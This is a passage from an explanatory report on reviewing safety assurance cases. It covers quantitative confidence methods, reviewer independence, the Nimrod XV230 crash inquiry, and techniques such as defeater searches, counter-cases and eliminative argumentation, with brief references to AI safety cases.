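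A high weight of evidence isn't always enough, either. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, learning that a card is an ace is evidence that it is the ace of hearts. Good's measure gives this evidence a weight of 1.23, higher than for the developer's tests, but the card is still only 25 per cent likely to be the ace of hearts. They conclude that each part of a compound claim needs its own support, and here nothing supports "hearts". A claim can also pass a threshold on weight alone and still be probably false, if it was improbable enough to begin with. A reviewer should therefore check the final belief in the claim as well as the weight.

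The developer can respond to the reviewer's doubts by adding evidence, but some additions help much more than others. If *E*₁ is the existing evidence and *E*₂ is new, Bloomfield and Rushby show that

*P*(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / *P*(*C* | *E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

New evidence therefore helps most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After one clean round of tests, a similar round will probably be clean too, whether or not the program is correct. A clean result from static analysis is less predictable, so it usually adds more support.

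Improving the oracle also helps. Bloomfield and Rushby's later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), uses a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, to study a program whose oracle may be wrong. Using invented probabilities, they report that an incorrect program passes its tests 33 per cent of the time. This falls to 13 per cent if the developer first makes sure that the specification is easy to test, which makes a sound oracle more likely. The inputs printed with the example would give about 14 and 8 per cent, but with either set of figures the improvement comes from a better oracle, not more tests.

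### Who sets the threshold

Rushby allows the threshold to differ from one claim to another, which makes sense because claims differ in how much depends on them and how easily developers can support them. Version records are easy to keep, and the testing argument fails without them, so a reviewer can reasonably insist on near certainty about them. Rushby concedes that credible probabilities are hard to obtain, and expects skilled people usually to decide without calculating anything. According to the slides, the numbers belong to a model that guides judgment and are "not solid estimates".

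A developer who picks the evidential threshold after seeing the results can pick one that the results meet. The deciding authority is therefore better placed to set it, preferably before the developer gathers the evidence. Aviation regulators do something similar when they demand more evidence for more critical software.

A less critical system can have lower thresholds, but people should then have less confidence in a case that is called sound. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a developer who replaces a demanding measure of test coverage with an easier one and lowers the threshold to match, which leaves the case sound. A reviewer told that a case is sound should therefore ask what thresholds its developers used.

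For the top claim, Rushby offers a principled way to choose a number, based on work by Strigini and Povyakalo. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner to be so rare that none is likely in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which means 100 million to a billion flights. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no faults, and *f* the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have faults. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is then

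*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If assurance justifies 90 per cent confidence that the software has no faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies. Rushby does not think this is enough alone, because a regulator who approved ten types of aircraft on this basis should expect one of them to have faulty software. The second term has to contribute too, and confidence in it comes from failure-free flights, starting with test flights.

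### How doubt accumulates

A target of 90 per cent for the top claim is very demanding for the claims below it. Bloomfield and Rushby used to offer two ways to calculate the total. Under the product method, confidence in a claim is the product of the confidence in its subclaims. If a case depends on 100 independent claims and each is 99 per cent certain, this gives

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If confidence in the top claim is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of a hundred independent claims, each must be about 99.9 per cent certain for the total to reach 90 per cent. The sum of doubts is a more cautious method because it does not assume that the claims are independent. It adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 per cent, so a hundred doubts of 1 per cent leave no guaranteed confidence in the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise warns that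 typical AI safety arguments are large, so small doubts about individual pieces of evidence can become significant in total.

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their earlier paper withdrawing their recommendation of both methods for general use. Neither method takes account of why the subclaims support the claim above them. Perversely, deleting a piece of evidence and the part of the argument that uses it raises the calculated confidence.

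Their replacement starts with the relationship between the subclaims. The table below compares its results with the old sum of doubts for three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

| Relationship between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: different kinds of evidence for the same claim, with independent weaknesses | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
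| Containment: one subclaim already covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Partition: separate and equally important parts of the problem, such as different hazards | Take the average | 85% |
| Cumulative: each subclaim builds on the ones before | Multiply, using confidence in each subclaim given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Sum of doubts: all must be true, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the total doubt from 100% | 55% |

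The cumulative result assumes that confidence in the later subclaims rises to 89 and 95 per cent once the earlier ones are true. The developer uses a weighted average instead when the parts of a partition differ in importance.

Roughly the same starting figures can therefore justify confidence anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent. A reviewer may achieve more by questioning the relationship between subclaims than by arguing over whether one deserves 85 or 80 per cent. For example, if a developer describes testing and static analysis as diverse, the reviewer can ask whether both rely on the same specification, since a mistake in it could make both give wrong results.

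When a developer combines confidence from two sources of evidence but is unsure that they are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined figure by the developer's confidence that they are. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence and static analysis gives 90 per cent, which combine to give 99.5 per cent if the two are independent. If the developer is only 90 per cent sure that they are independent and sufficiently diverse, the result falls to 89.5 per cent. This looks too low, because testing alone gave 95 per cent and the developer still has that evidence even if static analysis adds nothing.

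The product method is still correct for cumulative arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer claims that it will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, update the safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. Confidence in these steps is 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Summing the doubts gives zero confidence in the claim, but each step depends on the one before, so the correct answer is the product, about 22 per cent.

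For the case with 100 claims, confidence is still about 37 per cent if the claims form a chain, but it is now 99 per cent if they concern 100 equally important hazards, because their confidence levels are averaged. That average can hide a serious weakness. If the developer has no confidence at all that the design deals with one of the hazards, it falls only to 98 per cent.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

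Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), had already found this problem in other methods. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted, and one used weighted averages. The researchers reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them slightly and looked for absurd results.

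Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 but could not fairly test the other three. Two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to variation. Later summaries by Rushby and by Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless say that all 12 failed.

In six techniques, good evidence could mask bad or missing evidence. Graydon and Holloway tested an example for one of these techniques that has 21 hazards. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. When they then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

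Another technique gave 86 per cent confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was only 0.1 per cent. A third used a questionnaire to rate the hazard list. Graydon and Holloway imagined a list compiled by one very incompetent engineer and checked by another, with good documentation of their independence, workshop attendance and long history of incompetence. The list can still earn a very high rating because the questionnaire covers only whether information about competence exists.

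Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods combine two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. In their approach, people resolve the defeaters and use logic to check soundness before they calculate anything. Nobody would accept the claim about the hazard with unfavourable evidence, so the top claim would be unsupported and there would be no score to mislead anyone. The same would happen if nobody trusted the hazard list.

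This is a good answer to extreme examples, but it depends heavily on the thresholds. Logic stops the calculation only if somebody has judged the evidence for the hazard to be too weak. If a developer sets a generous threshold and accepts weak evidence, the claim counts as true and the average can hide the weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the weak subclaim can then show up in the numbers, but a reviewer has to look at the individual figures and not just the one at the top.

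Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on the division of hazards. If one subclaim has 95 per cent confidence and another has 50, the average is 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller piece would change. Their own weighted formula provides a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5 per cent if the ten pieces share the weight of the original subclaim. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of equal weights, which the inventors used in every example where Graydon and Holloway found weights for an argument over hazards.

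Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. But they also mention the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious, unquantified doubts about seals in cold weather.

Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint was that inventors seldom test their methods beyond giving an example with a plausible answer. Only two of the 12 proposals included empirical evidence: an experiment with 31 master's students, and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. They wanted researchers to test whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

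Newer proposals still rely heavily on examples. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a method that tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, and illustrates it with one simple assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in their oracle example were "plucked from the air". In a revised version of their report (2026), they recommend their calculations only as an additional tool, and still judge a case mainly by logic and by how well it withstands challenge.

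## What makes a reviewer independent

Two honest engineers can disagree about how easily a faulty program could have produced the same clean test results. No calculation will settle their disagreement, so a reviewer who would lose money or a job by rejecting a case can lean towards the developer's estimate without saying anything plainly false. Safety standards therefore often call for an independent reviewer. Independence has several parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

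| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewer? | A manager who wants approval can fire a reviewer who refuses it. |
| Who pays? | An outside firm may go easy on a client in the hope of another contract. |
| Who chooses? | The developer can pick someone agreeable, or someone who knows too little to object. |
| Who sets the scope? | The contract can leave out the part of the system that later fails. |
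| What may the reviewer see? | The reviewer may get a summary and never see the records behind it. |
| Who controls publication? | The client can keep a critical report to itself. |
| Can the reviewer stop a release? | Management can read a critical report and release the system anyway. |

Someone who reviews a case uninvited owes the developer nothing, but sees only what the developer published and cannot delay the release. A safety manager inside the company may see everything and have the power to stop a release, but works for people who want it to go ahead.

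Reviewers vary in how much power they have to stop a release. In *Independence and Safety*, which is about self-driving taxis, Koopman asks whether a negative assessment blocks the release, gives the company a list of things it must fix first, or is advice that management regularly ignores. Some regulators issue a "letter of no objection", which means they have examined the case and are satisfied, but the company remains responsible. One answer in the ISA Working Group's *Is independence an overrated virtue?* (2020), a set of replies to questions from British safety assessors, calls this reasonable in many ways but warns that it can lead to weak regulation when a lot depends on getting a system into service.

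Koopman favours requiring a positive assessment before release, because managers facing a deadline then have to work on passing the assessment. This requirement also gives them a reason to pressure the assessor, so the assessor's power to block a release is of little use if those managers can fire the assessor.

### Organisational distance and incentives

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines independence by the reviewer's place in the organisation. It has four levels:

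- **I0 and I1:** the reviewer is a different person from the one who produced the work. The standard recommends the review at I0 and requires it at I1.
- **I2:** the reviewer is independent of the team that produced the work.
- **I3:** the reviewer is independent of the department that produced it.

According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry's association, how independent a safety assessment must be depends on the system's safety integrity level. This level is higher for functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

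Koopman considers these levels a start, but says they assume a traditional car company with competent reviewers and sensible senior managers. Koopman's stricter definition of independence requires reviewers to be technically competent and to have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome", apart from their duty to use sound professional judgment.

Suppose an assessor at a self-driving taxi company works in a separate safety department, reports to a different manager from the engineers and had no part in the design. This satisfies I3. But the assessor also holds a few million dollars in stock options that will become worthless if the assessor withholds approval and the company misses its deadline. The review fails Koopman's test, even if nobody mentions the options. A review board from another department could also satisfy I3 and fail Koopman's test if its members knew a lot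 about road operations but very little about machine learning.

Conversely, a competent colleague on the same team who had nothing to gain from either answer would satisfy Koopman's wording but fail I2. This must be rare, since teammates usually share a manager and a deadline.

Koopman's definition is closer to what matters but harder to apply, because a reviewer's finances and friendships are mostly private, while anyone can check an organisation chart. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, combines the two approaches. As Koopman describes it, reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest and the basis of their competence, must not have worked on the development, and must have a sufficiently separate chain of management. For life-critical systems, an external body must also confirm their independence.

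### The independent safety assessor

British industry calls this reviewer an independent safety assessor. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) requires assessors to avoid anything that might call their impartiality into question, and advises them to justify their independence in writing. They may give a client general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but should not recommend a design or a specific remedy for a hazard, because they would later have to judge their own suggestion. The FRC, which regulates company auditors in the UK, similarly forbids audit firms from selling a client other services that would compromise their independence.

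The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) has the assessor first understand the system and what could go wrong with it, and then decide how rigorous the assessment should be. The rigor depends on how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and on the worst harm the system could do. Developers may make mistakes because the work is unfamiliar or because long experience has made them complacent. The assessor must not rely on the risk level claimed in the case, because a case that badly underestimated the danger would then receive only a light review.

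The rigour of a review consists of its coverage, depth and method. Coverage is how many strands of the argument the assessor examines, which might include every hazard or only a sample. Depth is how far the assessor follows each strand towards the underlying evidence. Method is how the assessor checks what they examine. For a low-risk system, the assessor might just check that a calculation looks plausible, but for a dangerous one they might repeat it by a different method. If the case lacks evidence at the depth the assessor needs, that is a weakness in the case and does not justify a shallower review.

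Assessors must then support their own verdict with argument and evidence. The client may comment on a draft of the report but may not veto it or require changes. If the client rejects the findings, the code tells assessors to do their best to warn those responsible for the system's safety, who can include the safety authority.

These rules protect what the assessor writes, but they do less to control who chooses and pays the assessor, or what happens after the assessor reports. David (2012) notes in *Challenges for MoD ISAs*, a set of slides on military assessors, that authority and responsibility remain with the assessor's customer. The customer's contract also limits the work, and the ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* warns that safety may suffer if the contract does not permit an adequate assessment. As of 2020, no one regulated safety assessors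 in the UK, although the rail and aviation industries had their own registration schemes.

### Competence

An independent reviewer is of little use without the expertise to understand the system. Koopman points out that technical experts can easily give an account in which a less expert reviewer finds nothing wrong. Such a reviewer can confirm that a hazard analysis exists and that the right people signed it, but cannot judge whether it is any good. One person seldom knows enough to assess a complex system, so the ISA Working Group expects a team to have the necessary skills collectively and to bring in specialists to fill any gaps.

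Those specialists may be hard to find outside the project. At the 2020 seminar, someone who had worked on one system for 20 years complained that the only really competent people were "lost in the supply chain", and asked how to use their knowledge without a conflict of interest. The ISA Working Group replied that contracts with suppliers can provide for such help and protect the experts' independence, but that there are no "free lunches". The US aviation regulator accepts a conflict of interest in return for expertise when it lets manufacturers' employees make findings on its behalf.

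A cheaper compromise is to have insiders explain the system and an outside reviewer judge the assurance case. This works only if the reviewer knows enough to ask good questions and recognize bad answers.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the crew of the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 received a fire warning just after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan. Six minutes later, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave's summary of the inquiry, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a fuselage bay and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire suppression system.

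The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot pipework in about 1979 and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to discover it. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

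BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. An open hazard is an unresolved defeater, and under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules the claim that the aircraft was safe would be unsupported if even one remained. Yet at meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, and the inquiry found that it had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained.

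The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself. It had handed management of the safety case to a relatively junior employee, who assessed hazards in a "slapdash" manner, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. The team rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". In a later speech to the nuclear industry, he said the case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay, even though having fuel so close to hot pipes was obviously risky.

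It is unclear exactly what the ministry asked QinetiQ to do. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ never clarified its role. David's slides describe QinetiQ as an adviser in practice and not formally an auditor. Even an adviser had to know what was in the case, but QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed employee to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

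QinetiQ was a different company from BAE Systems, one author of the case, and so had more separation from it than I3 requires. But QinetiQ depended commercially on the other author, the project team, which was its customer. The team wrote the last part of the case and also decided whether to accept BAE Systems' work. David, citing the inquiry's report, says there was tension between QinetiQ and the team, and that QinetiQ was anxious to stay on good terms and not lose business.

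Money is only part of the explanation. A firm that fears losing its contract may soften its criticisms, but QinetiQ had not read enough to form any. It had no clear instructions, and Haddon-Cave describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer can share such an assumption without any pressure from a client. Inspectors with no contract to protect can also miss false claims. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case to the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused a disease outbreak. Environmental health officers failed to notice that the plan included physically impossible claims about how quickly the meat cooled.

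QinetiQ would not have needed much expertise to discover that the safety case was unfinished. Haddon-Cave's criticism implies that anyone who read the reports carefully would have found the open hazards. Recognizing that hazard H73 was not tolerable would have required more knowledge of the aircraft.

After the inquiry, BAE Systems said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The exact source of the fuel is uncertain because most of the wreckage disappeared, but that uncertainty does not excuse the open hazards or the unread reports. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the findings.

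### The case for closeness

Some people object that this kind of independence makes reviews worse, because only those close to a system really understand it. Much of the Nimrod story supports them. None of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had any part in the safety case, and few knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave found that outside consultants often wrote military safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen. At an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a railway inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

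Haddon-Cave recommended bringing military safety cases in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers. Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, also calls for "thorough independence" in regulation, auditing and enforcement. Both are possible if the people who write a safety case work closely with the aircraft and the reviewers are separate from them. But one recommendation would have made the regulator the owner of each aircraft's safety case, so someone else would have had to review it.

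The objection also confuses closeness to a system with closeness to the people who wrote its safety case. A senior RAF commander, commenting on the air force's own earlier investigation of the crash, noted that air and ground crews know most about how their aircraft operate and have the greatest personal interest in safety. A reviewer can learn from them without depending on the project team for work. Crews are not infallible, though. The Nimrod fleet's history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm, and people who often see a fault may stop worrying about it.

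A client can also change what it rewards. *Guidance, Best Practice and FAQs* (2011), from the Ministry of Defence's equipment branch, DE&S, reports that a working group the ministry set up after the accident found that project teams generally hired their own safety auditors and that nobody analysed the audit findings for wider lessons. According to David's slides, the ministry came to expect "Hard Questions", and assessors who did not seem challenging lost their contracts. This gives a firm that wants more work a reason to object. However, the client still decides what counts as challenging, and a firm could impress it with many minor objections.

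Rotating reviewers is another remedy. A reviewer who stays for years comes to understand the system but may also grow used to its faults and friendly with its engineers. A replacement brings fresh doubts but has to learn the system, and until then depends more on the developer's explanations. Replacing a review team's members one at a time would preserve some of the team's knowledge. Rotation alone would probably not have saved XV230, because QinetiQ's successor would have had the same customer and vague role.

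If there are two reviewers, one can work closely with the developer while the other keeps its distance. The Ministry of Defence did something similar after it established a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010. An outside body, the MAA External Audit Panel, examined the regulator's progress against Haddon-Cave's recommendations. But a second reviewer adds little if each relies on the other to check the work. In the Nimrod case, the project team and QinetiQ both signed off BAE Systems' work, though neither had checked it properly.

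Publishing a review lets outsiders judge it. The defence secretary commissioned the Nimrod inquiry, and its staff included military personnel, so it had ties to the ministry. But Haddon-Cave could examine 30 years of the aircraft's history, and the government published the result as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It criticised ten people by name, five of them from the ministry, including two four-star officers. Some reviews cannot be published because they contain military or commercial secrets, but the reviewer could still publish a short statement of what they had read, how many hazards remained open and who had paid the reviewer. For the Nimrod safety case, an honest statement would have disclosed that the independent adviser had read none of BAE Systems' reports.

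## Ways of challenging a case and how many flaws they find

After reading every report, an independent reviewer still has to choose how to challenge the case. There are four main ways to do this, and each makes some kinds of flaw easier to find than others.

| Form of challenge | Where the reviewer starts | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise review | The developer's argument, one step at a time | Irrelevant reasons, unclear terms and unsupported claims | Whatever the developer left out |
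| Search for defeaters | Each claim, and what could undermine it | Overlooked conditions and counter-evidence | Several small doubts that add up to a serious one |
| Counter-case | The opposite conclusion | Routes to harm that cut across several parts of the case | Flaws that play no part in the chosen route |
| Separate assessment | The system itself | Missing hazards, or a top claim that is too narrow | Errors deep in the developer's evidence |

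A reviewer can use several of these methods on the same case, but a separate assessment works best before the reviewer opens it. Someone who has studied the developer's list of hazards will find it hard to draw up a fresh one.

### Stepwise review

Kelly devised a review process that starts with understanding the argument and ends with criticising it. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a guide to a common notation for drawing cases as trees, includes this process. It also contains an unfinished case for a fictional factory press, which is useful for showing what a reviewer does at each stage.

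1. Comprehension: the reviewer works out what the developer is arguing. Here the top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in one particular plant. The developer supports it by addressing each known operating hazard and by showing that the press complies with the relevant standards and regulations.
2. Form: the reviewer checks that the parts of the argument connect properly. One subclaim is that the press will halt safely if anyone tampers with its safety cage, but the developer has not yet supported it with anything.
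3. Sufficient detail: the reviewer checks that the developer has written enough for a reader to judge the argument. "All identified operating hazards", for example, means little without the list.
4. Criticism: the reviewer asks whether the reasons justify the conclusion. The list covers hands trapped by the plunger, hands trapped by the drive machinery, and an upper body trapped by the drive machinery. It does not mention an upper body trapped by the plunger. There may be a good reason for this, such as a narrow opening, but the reviewer should ask for it.

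For the last stage, Diemert and colleagues describe a method by Holloway and Wasson. The reviewer isolates each step and asks whether its syntax is proper, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether its conclusion is justified.

Stepwise review thoroughly checks what is written in the case. The missing plunger hazard is easy to notice because the other three form a pattern. If the developer had overlooked a fire in the hydraulic fluid, no gap would be visible, and a reviewer could approve every step without thinking of fire.

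### Searching for defeaters

A reviewer who searches for defeaters also works through the developer's claims, but asks what could make each one false or remove its support, and records any doubt at that point in the argument.

Hawkins demonstrates this with the infusion pump, which gives patients insulin. The hazard log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A search for challenges produces four doubts. The design document may not match the pump as built, someone may modify the pump, patients may use it in ways the makers did not intend, and the log may be incomplete. The makers can dismiss the doubt about modification because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. But the search also finds a report of an unlogged hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, so the makers have to add it to the log and write a new branch of the argument. A reviewer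 who checked only that the argument dealt with the three logged hazards would have missed the allergic reaction.

Searching for defeaters is difficult because it depends on imagination and has no natural end. Bloomfield and colleagues compare it to hazard analysis, since a defeater threatens an argument much as a hazard threatens a system, but they leave search methods to a separate document.

A list of common types of defeater can at least prompt a reviewer who has run out of ideas. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched 20 years of research for published defeaters. Many of the papers they found included part of an assurance case but no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from 10 papers, including some of their own on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories.

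| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The developer infers from a new battery that the flight will succeed |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structure | The drone's ground station has no backup transmitter |
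| Adversary | Someone jams the communications on purpose |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The categories overlap and come from a small number of published arguments. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that following a fixed list may make people less creative in thinking of new kinds of defeater. They have not tested whether reviewers find more flaws with the list than without it.

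### Counter-cases and risk cases

A developer can sometimes answer every defeater separately and still have a dangerous system. Suppose a reviewer of the factory press points out that operators may tie back the safety cage to clear a jam, that the automatic halt may fail, and that nobody may be near the emergency stop. The developer can answer each doubt by pointing to the other two protections. A challenger who writes a counter-case looks for a way all three could fail together. Perhaps the night operator works alone and ties back the cage with a strap that also blocks the sensor for the automatic halt. The challenger needs evidence for this story, just as the developer does for the case, and the developer can dispute the story in return.

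Leveson's advice to certify a system by trying to show that it is unsafe leads naturally to this kind of challenge. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that institutions deciding whether to allow an AI system consider the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system's risks are unacceptable. If the developer argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, for example, the author of the risk case would look for ways it could. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case wrote counter-cases of this sort.

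The Nimrod inquiry proposed "Risk Cases" as a new name for the developer's own document. This may change the authors' attitude, but it does not give anyone else the job of challenging the case.

The developer still has to establish safety when challengers write a counter-case, because a failed counter-case is only as reassuring as the effort and skill that went into it. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the court acquits the defendant if the prosecution fails to prove guilt. A regulator who applied that rule would approve a system whenever the challengers ran out of time or money. The challengers also need not prove that the system will cause harm. If they identify a credible route to harm that the developer cannot rule out, the top claim is unsupported.

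### Separate assessment

In a separate assessment, the reviewer begins with the system and asks what would have to be true for it to be safe. Someone assessing the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency might start with the claim that nothing else in the plant can interfere with a shutdown. They would work out what could interfere, and only then look for answers in the developer's case.

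This is the best protection against Leveson's fear that reviewers will adopt the developer's way of thinking. It can reveal that the developer has left out a hazard or has proved the wrong thing, such as the safety of the shutdown equipment in isolation. But it is expensive, and the assessor knows the system less well than its builders do. The assessor is also unlikely to discover that an engineer used last year's version records, because finding that error requires reading the developer's evidence.

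### Eliminative argumentation

Developers can build the negative point of view into the case itself. In eliminative argumentation, they start with the claim that the system is unsafe, list the reasons it might be, and try to refute them all. If they succeed, the system is not unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein turned it into a method for assurance.

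Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a newly installed electric light. A simple version runs as follows:

*If the light is faulty, then the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. None of these is faulty. Therefore the light is not faulty.*

The first sentence is logically equivalent to "if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound, the light is sound", which is the main step of an ordinary positive argument. Turning the argument around therefore adds no logical strength. Both versions fail if the developer has overlooked something, for example that a working bulb may soon wear out.

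Any advantage of the method must come from its effect on the people who use it. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems, writes that the method uses confirmation bias "positively", because an engineer who has to argue that a system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is. This is plausible, but the same engineer then has to eliminate the doubts, and has as much reason as any other developer to dismiss them too easily. An engineer can also avoid an awkward doubt by never listing it.

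### CERN's collider

The most detailed evidence on eliminative argumentation comes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Either of its two particle beams can badly damage the machine if it strays, so a protection system monitors for problems and diverts the beams into a large graphite block, ideally within 400 millionths of a second.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes how three engineers and a doctoral student wrote a case for this protection system from 12 public documents. The engineers came from Critical Systems Labs, a small company that specialises in such cases. The finished argument had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters, and took 91.9 working days. The protection system itself cost roughly 200 million dollars.

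The team's top claim is that the protection system protects the collider against damage from stray beams, not that the system is unsafe. The defeaters appear further down, each beginning with "unless". For example, one claim is that a request to remove the beams will get through in less than 100 microseconds, unless damage to the signal loop interferes. The answer is that a damaged loop carries no signal, and the system treats the absence of a signal as a request to remove the beams.

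Other defeaters exposed connections between parts of the system. Each team member wrote about one subsystem. The branch on beam removal included the claim that the absorbers could safely take stray particles. That is true of a normal beam but may not be if the density of particles is abnormal, and the removal equipment does not control that density. The team found the answer in a colleague's branch, which described how monitors check the beam. The team found all six such links between branches while dealing with defeaters.

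Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the work. They agreed that all 102 of the defeaters that the team had classed as relevant were relevant. They also found six that the team had missed or misjudged: two that it had dismissed as irrelevant, three that it had written as ordinary claims, and one that was entirely new. Viger and colleagues calculate two scores from this:

- precision, the share of the team's defeaters that were relevant: 102 / 102 = 1
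- recall, the share of all relevant defeaters that the team found: 102 / (102 + 6) = 0.94

The high recall figure counts only the defeaters that somebody noticed. If the experts and the team had overlooked another 50, recall would be 102 / 158, or 65 per cent. The experts also attended a presentation of the argument and received the team's list before they gave their verdict, which made it easier to agree with the list than to think of what was missing from it. The comparison would have been more informative if they had first written down their own doubts.

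The precision figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a relevant defeater may already be known. Of the 104 defeaters judged relevant after the review, CERN had already dealt with or at least partly understood 94. The other 10 were more useful, since the public documents did not show how CERN handled them. The collider had been running for years and had extensive documentation, and Viger and colleagues expect both scores to be lower for less mature systems.

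### Two readers and 45 fallacies

The CERN study measured how well a team found doubts while writing a case. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues did something closer to an outside review. They chose three real safety cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The cases covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, and the management of Europe's airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked any reasoning they considered faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

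| Safety case | Found by reader A | Found by reader B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Some of the fallacies matter for safety. In the whole-airspace case, the authors argued that each region was safe and concluded that the airspace was safe, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Both readers noticed this. In the case for reducing vertical distance, the authors gave four reasons to believe that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training is good.

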